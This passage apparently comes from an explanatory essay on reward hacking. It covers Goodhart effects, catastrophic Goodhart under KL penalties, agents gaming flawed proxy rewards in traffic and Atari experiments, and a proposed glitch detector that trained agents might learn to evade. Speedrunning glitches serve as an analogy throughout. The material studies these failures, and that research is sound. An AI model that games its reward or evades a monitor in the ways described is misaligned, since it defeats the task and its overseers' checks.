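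Barzdukas and colleagues tested the idea on small language models. They first trained a model to answer about half the time as "Alice" and half the time as "Bob". Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the opposite. They then rewarded correct answers on A questions only. The reward ignored the names, but the model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on A questions and fell from 40 percent to zero on B questions, although the questions were the same apart from the label. This supports the view that reward selects among strategies a model already has. But the two strategies started out about equally common, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a rare strategy would become common.

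In a neural network, strategies also share parameters, so an update that raises one can raise or lower another. Moya and colleagues worked out what this means for a verifier that accepts all correct answers and some wrong ones. They call the accepted wrong answers hacks. Let G stand for correct answers, H for hacks and N for rejected answers. For each group, let s be the direction in which a change to the parameters raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest, and let q be the share of accepted answers that are hacks. This share grows if and only if

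(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The second term is never negative, and for given directions it increases with q, so hacks tend to reinforce their own growth once they are common. While they are rare, the first term matters more. It is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers, and negative if those changes favour correct answers over hacks. A hack that earns no more than a correct answer can therefore spread or die out. Moya and colleagues stress that the condition describes a single moment of training and doesn't guarantee continued growth.

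### Rare, extreme errors

The compounding argument concerns exploits that work nearly every time, while another argument concerns outputs so rare that nobody would see them in ordinary use. The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant (2018) gives the informal version in *Optimization Amplifies*. He imagines drawing a million random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance that any given number exceeds 4 is about 0.003 percent (the post gives 0.006 percent, which would also count values below −4). But selecting the largest of the million almost certainly gives a number above 4.

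Strong optimisation also makes small errors in the objective matter more. In Garrabrant's other example, the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the aim is to pick the one furthest from 0.499. With ten numbers, the winner may be near either end, and changing 0.499 to 0.501 makes little difference. With a million numbers, the winner is almost certainly close to 1, and the same change almost certainly moves it close to 0.

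The Arbital article *Goodhart's Curse* applies this reasoning to estimates of value. A search for the highest estimate tends to find options whose value is overestimated, and following the gradient of a flawed estimate has the same effect. One remedy is to distrust very high estimates in proportion to their uncertainty, but this requires an accurate estimate of the uncertainty, and a wide search will also find the places where that estimate is wrong. The name refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes several distinct ways this happens. In each, a metric that can improve a system becomes useless or harmful when it is optimised too far.

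The damage the search does depends on how often large errors occur. Suppose that the proxy reward of a response is V + X, where V is its true quality and X is an error. Let V have a standard deviation of 1, and let X be zero except in one response in a million, where it is between 1,000 and 10,000. The highest-scoring of 100 responses will almost certainly have no error, and its true quality will average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring of ten million will almost certainly have an error. Because the size of the error determines which response scores highest, its true quality will be only average, which is worse than the result of searching 100.

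Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model learns to predict people's judgements and a language model trains on its predictions. Developers usually add a penalty for departing from the original model. If Q(x) is the probability of response x under the original policy and P(x) its probability under the new one, the penalty is proportional to the KL divergence,

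KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

Training then maximises the expected reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Such a penalty can stop the compounding described above. If the agent chooses between only two strategies, the best policy under the penalty weights each strategy's original probability by e^(r/β). An exploit that starts at 0.1 percent overtakes honest work only if β is below (r_E − r_H)/6.9, which is about 0.11 when honest work succeeds 20 percent of the time and about 0.007 when it succeeds 90 percent of the time. But the penalty must be measured against the original policy. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) points out that if the reference policy is updated during training, the effect of the reward accumulates each round and the policy can still concentrate on the highest-scoring outputs.

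Even a fixed reference policy gives no protection if rewards can be extreme enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, meaning that this chance multiplied by e^(tx) goes to infinity for every positive t. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high expected reward whose KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

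Suppose that, under the original policy, the reward exceeds any large value t with probability 1/t². One response in a million then has a reward above 1,000. If a new policy produces such responses 1 percent of the time, its average reward rises by about 10 or more, and its KL divergence from the original policy is 0.08. If it instead produces responses with rewards above a million once in 100,000 times, the average again rises by at least about 10, but the divergence is only 0.00015. If the reward were light-tailed, with probability e^(−t) of exceeding t, the same increase in average reward would require a divergence of about 10.

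The new policy behaves almost exactly like the original one, so its true quality hardly changes, provided that true quality is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues use the term catastrophic Goodhart for this combination of enormous reward and almost no real improvement. An exploit of this kind doesn't have to be reliable. If noise ruined nine in ten attempts at the million-point response, the policy could make ten times as many attempts and the penalty would still be tiny.

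Kwa and colleagues proved the opposite for errors that are light-tailed and independent of true quality. In that case, true quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens, as long as it has no upper bound. They obtained a similar contrast, under slightly stronger assumptions, for an agent that picks at random among responses above a reward threshold, so the result doesn't depend on the KL penalty. Independence is essential, however. In their example, errors are light-tailed but occur only in responses of middling quality, so selecting for a very high proxy reward picks out middling responses with large errors, and true quality never gets far above average.

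The heavy-tailed case may be uncommon in practice. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of sequences, some random and some written by a language model, with two open-source reward models. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result for random text. They also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. Producing the best input they found 1 percent of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. They could search only a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so extreme rewards may exist elsewhere.

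They also doubt that training would converge on a policy with almost no divergence even where one exists, since the theorem shows only that such policies score well. The problem cannot arise when the reward is bounded, as it is with a verifier that returns 0 or 1. For tasks with such a verifier, the compounding argument is more serious.

### What happened as agents became more capable

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of whether stronger optimisation leads to more gaming. They built nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards in four simulated environments: road traffic, epidemic response, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained networks of different sizes, the largest between 100 and 10,000 times the size of the smallest, depending on the environment. On five of the nine proxies, larger networks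 earned less true reward. On four of those five, the drop was abrupt and came with a change in behaviour.

In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The designer wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other cars a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road, so the many cars on the motorway kept their speed and the average went up, but the passengers on the slip road never arrived. This exploit requires no precision, so it would probably survive a good deal of noise in steering or braking.

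Pan and colleagues also varied other aspects of capability. When they let the traffic agent choose its acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. More testing in the epidemic simulation, which gave the agent better information, had a similar but smaller effect. In Riverraid, longer training first raised both rewards and then lowered the true reward. The traffic and epidemic results can support the opposite view, since coarser control and poorer information were associated with less gaming.

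Pan and colleagues found that agents gamed a proxy reward even when it correlated strongly with the true reward. They measured the correlation over 30 runs of each agent, and it was negative in only one of the four environments they tested. Where it was strongly positive, it was somewhat lower in trained agents than in agents near the start of training.

The other four proxies showed no such loss of true reward as networks grew. One rewarded the Riverraid agent for surviving without shooting, while the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so both rewards rose together. Some agents did get a high proxy reward by exploiting a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game went on. The experiments show that greater capability can produce gaming, but nine hand-made proxies are not enough to establish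 how often it does so elsewhere.

### Whether an exploit exists, and whether training finds it

All of these arguments assume that some exploit outscores the intended behaviour. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that some misspecification is inevitable, because nobody can translate everything a developer wants into a formal objective. That is plausible, but the right behaviour can still score highest under a misspecified reward, as the excellent policy did in the table. Garrabrant's post opens with a puzzle about whether any number greater than 2 consists only of 0s and 1s in every base from 2 to 6. One reader objected that if no such number exists, a superintelligence won't change that. Similarly, a search can only amplify flaws that the reward already has.

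Training also has to find the exploit. In the replicator equation, a strategy that starts with a share of zero stays at zero. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* likewise assumes, in its argument about repeated reward updates, that the initial policy gives some probability to outputs near the maximum. Real training works from samples, so even a positive probability may not be enough. If the agent would try an exploit once in a billion episodes, a run of a million episodes has about a one in a thousand chance of including it. The smooth growth in the equations begins only once the exploit turns up often enough to influence the updates. This may partly explain why gaming can appear suddenly when networks become larger.

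The compounding calculation also assumes that honest work never improves. Suppose instead that its success rate rises steadily from 20 to 98 percent over ten units of time and then stays there, while the exploit's stays at 95 percent. Under the replicator equation, the exploit's share climbs from 0.1 percent to about 3.6 percent, then starts to shrink when honest work overtakes it. It takes about another 120 units to return to 0.1 percent. If honest work had taken twenty units to improve, the exploit's share would have reached half before honest work overtook it.

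Designers can also repair the reward when they notice an exploit. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that a repaired proxy is unhackable over two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired proxy. This guarantee is far weaker than unhackability over all policies, but it covers the comparison a designer may care about most, between the system before and after training.

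Detecting an exploit requires information from outside the reward. Moya and colleagues proved that a complete record of training, including every answer, verifier label and gradient, is not enough to determine whether the verifier has accepted wrong answers, because the record would be the same if all the accepted answers were right. So no method that relies only on this record, including a penalty for departing from the original policy, can guarantee fewer hacks without sacrificing correct answers. Pan and colleagues tried to detect gaming by comparing an agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each of their detectors did, at best, slightly better than chance on at least one task.

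Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted answers for correctness and using the results to correct the training updates. In their experiment with a language model, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell, and the correction reversed the trend. The correction works only if it is strong enough to outweigh the effect of the verifier's reward.

The compounding example shows roughly how much auditing a simpler scheme would need. Suppose auditors check a random fraction of successful episodes and cancel the reward whenever they find the exploit. If honest work succeeds 90 percent of the time, checking a little over 5 percent of episodes is enough to make the exploit lose ground. If honest work succeeds only 20 percent of the time, the auditors have to check 79 percent. Adding a 5-point penalty to the lost reward would reduce that to just over 13 percent.

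## The case that it depends on which results count, and the evidence of speedrunning

The arguments for the two previous positions mostly compare strategies by their average reward. But people and algorithms sometimes keep only the best result, or try above all to avoid the worst one. The third position is that one selection rule can favour an exploit that another would remove, so the question has no general answer.

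Suppose that a player wants to finish a game as quickly as possible and knows two routes. The safe route always takes 1,000 seconds. The glitch route takes 940 seconds if a difficult glitch works, which happens 5 percent of the time, and 1,060 seconds if it fails. Its average time is

0.05 × 940 + 0.95 × 1,060 = 1,054 seconds,

so on average it loses by 54 seconds. But a player who makes 100 attempts and keeps only the fastest has a 1 − 0.95^100 chance, or 99.4 percent, of finishing at least once in 940 seconds. The table gives the expected time in seconds under several rules, and also shows what happens if practice raises the glitch's success rate to 60 percent.

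| Result that counts | Safe route | Glitch works 5 percent of the time | Glitch works 60 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1,000 | 1,054 | 988 |
| Best of 5 | 1,000 | 1,033 | 941 |
| Best of 14 | 1,000 | 999 | 940 |
| Best of 100 | 1,000 | 941 | 940 |
| Worst possible | 1,000 | 1,060 | 1,060 |

If a failed glitch loses 60 seconds, the glitch route is faster on average once the glitch works more than half the time. It is faster on average even at a 5 percent success rate if a failure loses only about 3 seconds or less.

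Keeping the best result favours variable strategies, whether or not they use glitches. If times on the safe route varied with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, the best of 100 attempts would average about 925 seconds. The safe route would then usually beat a glitch route that never took less than 940 seconds.

### Selection rules in training

Ordinary policy-gradient training optimizes average reward. Suppose an agent takes each route half the time and training rewards it for speed. Its average time is 1,027 seconds. A successful glitch is 87 seconds faster than average, so each success makes the agent more likely to take the glitch route. But 19 in 20 glitch attempts fail, and each failure is 33 seconds slower than average. Over many attempts the failures outweigh the successes, and the agent learns to take the safe route.

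A different reward can reverse this result. If the agent gets 1 point for finishing in under 950 seconds and nothing otherwise, the glitch route earns 0.05 points on average and the safe route earns none. Training to maximise average reward then favours the glitch, because only exceptionally fast runs earn anything.

Other methods keep the best result directly. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. If an agent that takes each route half the time makes 100 attempts, there is about a 92 percent chance that the fastest one uses the glitch successfully. Training the agent to imitate its fastest attempts would make the glitch more common, even though the glitch route is slower on average.

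An elitist evolutionary algorithm copies its highest-scoring genomes unchanged into the next generation. It has the same bias if it tests each genome only once. Repeated tests weaken the bias, because a genome that relies on the glitch has a 1 in 8,000 chance of succeeding three times in a row. However, if the simulator is deterministic and the algorithm stores the exact sequence of actions, a lucky attempt will succeed on every replay.

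Worst-case training would score the glitch route by its worst time, 1,060 seconds. Even if the glitch worked 99 percent of the time, training would favor the safe route unless an adversary could make that route slower still. If the safe route crossed a pit and a fall added 200 seconds, its worst time would be 1,200 seconds, and training would favor the glitch route.

### How speedrunners select

Speedrunners try to finish video games as quickly as possible, often using glitches. They play the same games under different selection rules, so speedrunning is a useful test of the conditional view. *We Call This Controller Skip* (Cook, Charity and colleagues, 2025), an overview of speedrunning for AI researchers, reports that Speedrun.com hosts over 5.4 million runs.

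A leaderboard ranks players by their fastest runs and ignores their other attempts, so players reset (abandon a run and start again) as soon as a run goes badly. A failed glitch therefore wastes much less time if it comes early in the run than if it comes late. In the example above, the player fails 19 times on average before the glitch works. If the glitch comes one minute into the run, the failures and the successful run take about 35 minutes in all. If it comes after 15 minutes, they take about five hours.

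At a charity marathon, by contrast, a runner gets one attempt in front of an audience and commonly replaces the riskiest tricks with slower, safer ones. Players in a head-to-head race can't start again either, so they need to recover well from mistakes. The same player may therefore use a glitch at home and avoid it on stage, even though its success rate hasn't changed.

In a tool-assisted speedrun, the author programs the inputs frame by frame and software plays them back, so there are no execution errors. Cook and colleagues point out that a human can match the best tool-assisted run but never beat it, because anyone could copy the human's inputs into a new tool-assisted run. The gap between the best human run and the best tool-assisted run is roughly the time that the best human players still lose to action noise.

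Most games have several leaderboards, called categories, with different rules. *Automating Speedrun Routing* (Groß, Zühlke and Naujoks, 2021) describes three common ones. An any% run has to reach the end of the game by almost any means, and usually relies on glitches. A 100% run has to complete every objective on a list the community has agreed on, and often uses glitches too. A glitchless run cannot use them.

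### The flagpole glitch in Super Mario Bros.

In Super Mario Bros., a platform game from 1985, Mario ends most levels by grabbing a flagpole. He normally waits on it until the flag reaches the bottom, then walks to a castle. If he grabs the pole from inside the block at its base, the game skips the wait.

Getting inside the block takes great precision. The game runs at about 60 frames per second and stores Mario's position in fractions of a pixel that the screen doesn't show. In Vice's *The 33 Year Quest for the Perfect Run of Super Mario Bros*, the former record holder darbian explained that the glitch works only for certain fractions, and that simply running and jumping in the first level doesn't produce them. Tool-assisted runs already used the glitch, but players thought it was impossible for a human or too hard to attempt in a record run.

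In September 2016, a glitch hunter called Sockfolder wrote a program that searched through Mario's possible movements and found a sequence that people could perform. A reply in *How do you do the flagpole glitch?*, a thread on Speedrun.com, gives the steps. The player jumps off a pipe and releases the run button on landing on a particular stair, then holds right and run for two frames and makes a full jump. The final presses of left and jump must each come on one exact frame. The landing and the two-frame run help bring Mario to the right fraction of a pixel, so the player doesn't have to judge a position that the screen doesn't show.

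Records fell within weeks. The runner Kosmic set one of 4:57.194 on 4 October 2016 with flagpole glitches in two levels, and darbian lowered it to 4:56.878 two days later. Kosmic said in Kotaku's *Why The Super Mario Bros. World Record Has Been Broken* (2016) that players had found Sockfolder's method "quite viable" after practising it. The article adds that the glitch comes so early that a player who misses it can restart without losing much time. The fastest possible first level takes about 21 seconds from switching on the console to touching the flagpole.

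Each flagpole glitch usually saves 21 frames, or about 0.35 seconds, because the game moves on to the next level only once every 21 frames. Players compare this to a bus that leaves every 21 frames, so someone who arrives one frame late has to wait for the next one. This rounding can hide small errors and make an easier method as good as a harder one. In *A different slightly faster way to 1-1 FPG*, another Speedrun.com thread, a player puts the saving at 15 frames with Sockfolder's method and 19 without it. The extra 4 frames make no difference if the next level starts at the same time either way.

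The harder method matters in World 8-1, where one player calculated that combining it with a faster start would save exactly 21 frames. In April 2021, the runner Niftski used a flagpole glitch and a faster start in that level during the first run under 4:55. Players will therefore return to harder methods when the best result requires them.

Even someone who can make thousands of attempts has reasons to prefer a reliable glitch. Darbian told Kotaku that two flagpole glitches had put him 42 frames ahead of his previous best, and that he had then chosen a slower strategy in World 4-2. The faster strategy, a glitch called "fast 4-2", worked for him only about 3 percent of the time. He entered the last world 21 frames ahead. He had replaced a fragile glitch with more reliable ones, but he still did not play the game as intended.

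By February 2018, the record was 4:56.462 and players were considering a run that would combine all the known tricks. Darbian told Vice that on a good day a player would manage the flagpole glitches in three levels about 30 percent of the time. He estimated 10, 40, 85 and 40 percent for the tricks in four other levels. Assuming the tricks succeed independently, a player would get through all of them about once in 245 attempts if 30 percent is the rate for all three flagpole glitches together, or about once in 2,700 if it is the rate for each. The player would still have to complete the final level, where Kosmic lost about 20 record-pace runs in one room in 2017.

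A strategy like this would be hopeless in a marathon. Darbian and others expected a perfect run to take just under 4:56, but he doubted that many people would make the tens of thousands of attempts needed for one. Seven months later, Kosmic finished in 4:55.913. He thought he had attempted between 30,000 and 40,000 runs since 2011.

### The credits warp in Super Mario World

Some glitches save far more than a fraction of a second. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024) describes a run of the 1990 game Super Mario World in which the player SethBling reached the end in 45 seconds without completing any levels. He jumped and threw shells in the first level until several objects stood at exact pixel positions. The game stores these positions in memory, and the right combination forms the address of another part of the program. SethBling then used an error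 in how the game loads its objects to make the console jump to that address, where the closing credits start.

By June 2020, another runner had brought the record down to 41 seconds. Forward and colleagues give no success rate, so we don't know how many attempts such a run takes. But the glitch changes the calculation in the earlier example. If the safe route takes 1,000 seconds, a failed attempt takes 40 and a successful one takes 41, the glitch route is faster on average whenever the glitch works more than about 4 percent of the time. A large enough advantage can make even a very fragile exploit worthwhile under the average rule.

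Players later used similar errors in a tool-assisted demonstration that reprogrammed Super Mario World while it was running. But breaking a game more thoroughly doesn't always produce a better time. A tool-assisted run of Super Mario Bros. by threecreepio and others makes the console execute code the players wrote, but it is slower than an ordinary any% run. Its exact inputs remove action noise, but the run still doesn't work every time on a real console, partly because the relative timing of the console's components varies between consoles and sessions.

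Discovering an exploit can be harder than executing it. Forward and colleagues report that players of The Legend of Zelda: The Wind Waker suspected for years that they could get past a certain barrier before somebody did so by accident, and that more years passed before anyone could repeat it. They also mention a player who completed a level of Super Mario 64 when a cosmic ray is believed to have changed one bit in the console's memory. Such an accident may produce an excellent result once, but it can't become a strategy unless players learn to reproduce it.

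### How fragile glitches become reliable

The 5 percent in the first example depends on the player and the method as well as the glitch. Cook and colleagues note that players first thought many Super Mario Bros. tricks were possible only in tool-assisted runs. Players still can't perform some of them, but others became possible as players improved or found different ways to trigger them.

Darbian's estimates show how quickly this can happen. In 2016, he succeeded about 10 percent of the time at the Bullet Bill glitch, in which Mario bounces off a flying enemy into the flagpole's block in World 8-2. In 2018, he put the success rate in that level at 40 percent on a good day. His estimate for World 4-2 rose over the same period from 3 percent to 40 percent, also on a good day, probably because players had switched to a method that involved clipping into a wall. These are one expert's rough guesses,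 but the changes are large enough to alter which of two strategies is better on average. For example, a trick that saves 21 frames when it works and loses 10 when it fails is worth trying only if it works more than about 32 percent of the time.

Players can also reduce variation in the game itself. The Bullet Bill glitch depends on when the enemy leaves its cannon. That timing looks random to an ordinary player, but the game's random numbers repeat if the player starts on the same 21-frame interval and keeps to the same timing. Runners therefore wait for a set time on the title screen so that the enemy appears as early as possible. This removes much of the variation that would have made the glitch fail, without making the glitch itself any more tolerant of variation.

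In 2018, a tool-assisted runner proposed an even faster method for World 4-2, known as "Lightning 4-2", but players thought it too difficult. Another player replaced the hardest part, a clip into a wall followed by a jump on an exact frame, with a bump into a block and a jump off a wall. Niftski used the new method in September 2023 to set a record of 4:54.631. GamesRadar's *There's a new Super Mario Bros speedrun world record* reported that this time was 22 frames from what players consider perfection.

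The best tool-assisted run that follows the same rules as human players takes 4:54.265. The human record was about 132 frames slower in February 2018, 22 frames slower in September 2023 and 4 frames slower in August 2026. Execution errors therefore now add almost no time to the top players' best runs.

The fastest tool-assisted run in the glitchless category takes 5:02.485, and Niftski came within 12 frames of it in January 2024. The any% record was then still 22 frames from its own limit, which fits the idea that glitches are harder to execute. Since then, the any% record has come closer to its limit than Niftski's glitchless run did to its own. More players compete in any%, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of glitches, and it doesn't cover ordinary attempts. But it gives little support to the idea that human error permanently rules out the faster, glitch-based route.

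Some evidence also comes from people who aren't champions. Forward and colleagues studied 237 glitches in four Super Mario games, taken from a player-maintained wiki. They reproduced all but three of the listed glitches in the three oldest games, but failed to reproduce those in Super Mario 64, which they attributed to a lack of skill. They don't report how many attempts each glitch took, and players are more likely to list a glitch on a wiki if people can repeat it. Even so, the result suggests that many known glitches don't require superhuman timing.

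### What the record data show

Individual games could be unusual, so it would help to have data on many of them. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, analysed 1,731 world records from 25 categories of popular games, each with at least 50 records. If R_t is the time of the t-th record, the typical improvement follows a power law:

log(R_t/R_{t+1}) ≈ A·t^β.

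For small improvements, the left-hand side is about equal to the fraction by which the time falls. Over the first 50 records, β averaged −0.93. With both constants at their average values, the first record typically falls by about 8 percent, the tenth by 1 percent and the fiftieth by 0.2 percent. Individual improvements vary widely around this trend, and about one in fifty is more than seven times larger than expected.

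Progress in a few of the 25 categories was also slow at first and then suddenly sped up. A new glitch could cause this, but so could an influx of players or a better route. Erdil and Sevilla did not record which techniques each run used, and they left the sudden changes for later research.

They did compare the records with a model of repeated attempts like the one in the first example. If every attempt is a draw from the same distribution, a record at the edge of the top 10 percent takes about 10 more attempts to beat. The new record will lie around the top 5 percent, so the next one takes about 20. If players make attempts at a constant rate, the time between records should therefore grow by a factor of about 2.7 with each record. In the data, the gaps either stayed constant or grew slowly.

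The number of attempts must therefore have grown very quickly, or the attempts must have improved, or both. The histories of individual glitches suggest that improvement was important, but Erdil and Sevilla warn that a model in which the number and quality of attempts can both change freely would fit any series of records. World records also leave out failed attempts, and they can't show how often a glitch works or whether glitches contribute more to progress than better execution of ordinary play.

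### Banning glitches that work too well

Speedrunning communities decide by discussion and vote what each category allows. Groß and colleagues write that a new glitch sometimes trivialises a run or part of one, and that players may respond by banning it or creating a separate leaderboard. Both responses respecify the objective so that the exploit no longer counts, much as a designer repairs a reward function.

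Speedrunners split Super Mario 64 into categories for 120, 70, 16, 1 and 0 stars. Players are meant to collect 70 stars before they reach the final boss, but glitches make shorter runs possible. One of these glitches uses a rabbit that Mario can carry. As Forward and colleagues explain, the game checks that Mario is within bounds while he holds the rabbit. When he puts it down, the game moves him back a few pixels without checking again, and this can push him through a locked door.

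Rules that ban glitches are evidence against the claim that action noise removes exploits. All human players make execution errors, and if errors were enough to remove a glitch, nobody would need to ban it. But the evidence is selective, because nobody bothers to ban a glitch that no human can perform. Communities also ban glitches for other reasons. Groß and colleagues mention that some players find glitchless runs more appealing to play or watch, and the most popular category of Minecraft speedruns is glitchless.

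Rules can also introduce exploits. The record-keeping organisation Twin Galaxies prohibited glitches in early Super Mario Bros. runs. In April 2007, the player andrewg submitted a run with glitches to a website that allowed them, and lowered the best time from 5:05.397 to 5:00.355. The earlier time was about five seconds slower largely because the rules had excluded the necessary techniques.

Players often judge an exploit by its effect on other people rather than by how it works. For *Players' Perception of Bugs and Glitches in Video Games*, Backus (2025) interviewed six experienced players, whose objections were mostly to exploits that spoiled a game for someone else. Backus also describes earlier research on a developer that patched a bug that let players avoid paying for items. The same developer described a bug that only helped players gather materials faster as a feature.

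### How far the comparison with learning agents goes

One objection to using speedrunning as evidence about AI is that runners rely on knowledge from outside the game. In *Submission #5862*, the tool-assisted runner MrWint analysed the disassembled code of Super Mario Bros. and extracted a simplified model of Mario's movement. He could then search all possible movements for the best way to gain speed, clip into a wall or perform the flagpole glitch. Sockfolder's method also came from a computer search. An agent that receives only the picture on the screen and a score has no such model to search.

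However, agents trained by evolution or reinforcement learning have found glitches just by playing the game. People sometimes do too, as when a player who asked on Speedrun.com how to do the flagpole glitch had already done it by accident. Cook and colleagues say that players often discover glitches accidentally, and that a glitch's usefulness isn't always obvious at first. Outside knowledge may matter most for the next step, turning one lucky event into a method that works regularly. A learning agent has to do this by repetition.

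An agent's controls may also prevent it from using some glitches. Cook and colleagues note that AI programs in a well-known Mario competition could choose an action only 25 times per second, while the original game runs at about 60 frames per second. Such a program couldn't perform a trick that depends on one exact frame. Speedrunners of Resident Evil 7 repeatedly open the settings menu to change the frame rate, and Cook and colleagues know of no game-playing agent with access to such settings. An agent may therefore fail to find a glitch because its actions are limited, even if the glitch itself would be reliable.

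Another objection is that speedrunners and developers have different goals. Backus cites earlier research arguing that speedrunners, as a community, redefine a game's goals for their own purposes. An any% runner wants a fast time, and the clock measures exactly that. The proxy and the true reward agree for the runner, so a glitch is closer to a welcome surprise than to specification gaming. It is an exploit only to developers who meant people to play the levels.

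This objection matters less for claims about robustness than for claims about why agents misbehave, because a late button press ruins a flagpole glitch whatever the player thinks of glitches. The difference in selection rules is more important. Leaderboards record the best of many attempts, so a strategy can succeed there even if ordinary policy-gradient training would reject it for its low average reward. The rising success rates are better evidence about agents trained on average reward, because they show that practice can make an exploit more reliable. But speedrunners practise a glitch on purpose, often by repeatedly reloading the same few seconds of a game. An agent gets that much practice only if the exploit already earns enough reward for training to keep it, or if the agent's designer starts many episodes just before the critical moment.

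### The speedrun ruiner

Researchers could use games to test defences against exploits as well as the ability to find them. *Speedrun ruiner research idea*, an online post, proposed a program that would monitor the memory of any video game, recognise glitches and block them. The post argued that a tool that could do this for games in general would probably also help to protect the reward functions and simulators used to train AI systems, as long as those systems were not superintelligent.

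The post suggests a way to score such a tool. The tool gains 10 points times the importance of each glitch it blocks, and loses 5 points times the benefit of any clever but fair behaviour it blocks by mistake. It also loses points if it needs many hours of glitch-free play as training data, and a game it makes unplayable scores −1. With these weights, a tool that blocks one glitch of importance 1 and fair techniques with a total benefit of 2 could break even.

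The scoring rule is itself slightly misspecified. To discourage tools that slow the game down, it multiplies the score by the proportion of frames dropped. Taken literally, this gives a score of zero to a tool that drops no frames. The author presumably meant the proportion of frames kept.

The main difficulty is telling skill from breakage. In the comments, the author suggested finding where a game stores the player's position, score and inventory, and watching for sudden changes. That might catch a player who passes through a wall and appears in another part of the level. But an ordinary warp pipe in Super Mario Bros. also moves Mario suddenly, by design. The check could also miss the flagpole glitch, which depends on differences of less than a pixel and whose visible effect is a missing animation.

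Experts disagree about the boundary too. Groß and colleagues discuss the game scholar James Newman's distinction between hidden possibilities in the intended mechanics and exploits of programming errors. In The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time, the hero moves faster backwards than forwards, so speedrunners cross much of the game backwards. Newman counts this as a hidden possibility, although it looks at least as strange as many glitches. Another scholar, Martin Ricksand, proposed that glitchless runs should allow a technique only if it doesn't contradict what is true in the game's fictional world. Groß and colleagues object that this rule misses technical glitches with no visible effect on that world, and that what is true in a fiction depends partly on its audience.

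One commenter on the post argued that if human feedback can teach a system to recognise a vague category such as "glitch", developers could use that feedback to train the agent directly and wouldn't need a separate detector, and that if it can't, the detector won't work either. The author conceded that this might be right, but replied that a detector could have different strengths and weaknesses from training on human feedback, and could be one of several safeguards that are easy to add. The reply seems reasonable, because a detector that reads a game's memory has information that a person watching the screen lacks.

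A detector also becomes part of the specification once developers use it in training. An agent that loses reward whenever the detector flags a glitch can learn to avoid the glitch or to use a version that the detector misses. The author raised this problem by asking whether an adversarial agent could easily defeat the tool in an ordinary game. The post includes no experiment. The author had thought of the idea 20 minutes earlier, and gave a 25 percent chance that someone could build a general tool and a 50 percent chance that its methods would transfer well to modern AI training.

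## Whether noise and variation remove exploits in games and simulators

Speedrunners use glitches on purpose, so their success is weak evidence of what a learning algorithm does in a noisy environment. Researchers can test that directly by adding a disturbance and measuring which strategies lose score. All but one of the main experiments date from before 2025 and used much weaker agents than current ones. These older results are mostly outdated as measures of ability, but they still show which strategies a given disturbance hurts.

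### Memorised action sequences in Atari games

Many of these experiments used the Arcade Learning Environment, software in which agents play Atari 2600 games and receive the score as their reward. In the original version, each game always began in the same state, and the same actions always produced the same result. An agent could therefore score well by memorising a good sequence of actions and ignoring the screen. Researchers wanted agents that respond to what they see, so memorisation exploited a flaw in the environment, even if each move was ordinary play.

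Machado and colleagues (2017) studied this exploit in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* with an algorithm called the Brute. It builds a tree of every history of actions and screens it has encountered. In a deterministic game, the Brute has to try an action only once after a given history to learn exactly what that action does there. It works backwards from the ends of the branches to find the best score it can reach from each point. It then replays the best sequence so far, with an occasional random action to look for improvements. In an earlier test with different rules, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

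Machado and colleagues then introduced a form of action noise called sticky actions. At each time step, the game has a 25 percent chance of repeating the last action it carried out and ignoring the agent's new one. If each action in a sequence differs from the one before, a sequence of ten goes as planned 5.6 percent of the time, and a sequence of twenty 0.3 percent. One unplanned repeat usually puts the Brute in a history it has never seen, so its memory doesn't help.

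The researchers trained the Brute and two ordinary reinforcement learning methods for 50 million frames, with and without sticky actions. The ordinary methods were DQN, which uses a neural network, and a version of SARSA that relies on fixed features of the screen. The table gives average scores over the last 100 games of training.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky | SARSA, deterministic | SARSA, sticky |
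|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 | 4,173 | 3,411 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 | 2,098 | 1,851 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 32.1 | 31.8 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 | 1,340 | 1,204 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 | 723 | 583 |

With action noise, the Brute lost between 62 and 96 percent of its score in every game except Freeway, where it hardly scored at all. DQN lost at most 11 percent and SARSA at most 19 percent. In Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute had the best score without noise and the worst with it. This is good evidence that action noise can remove an exploit that otherwise scores best.

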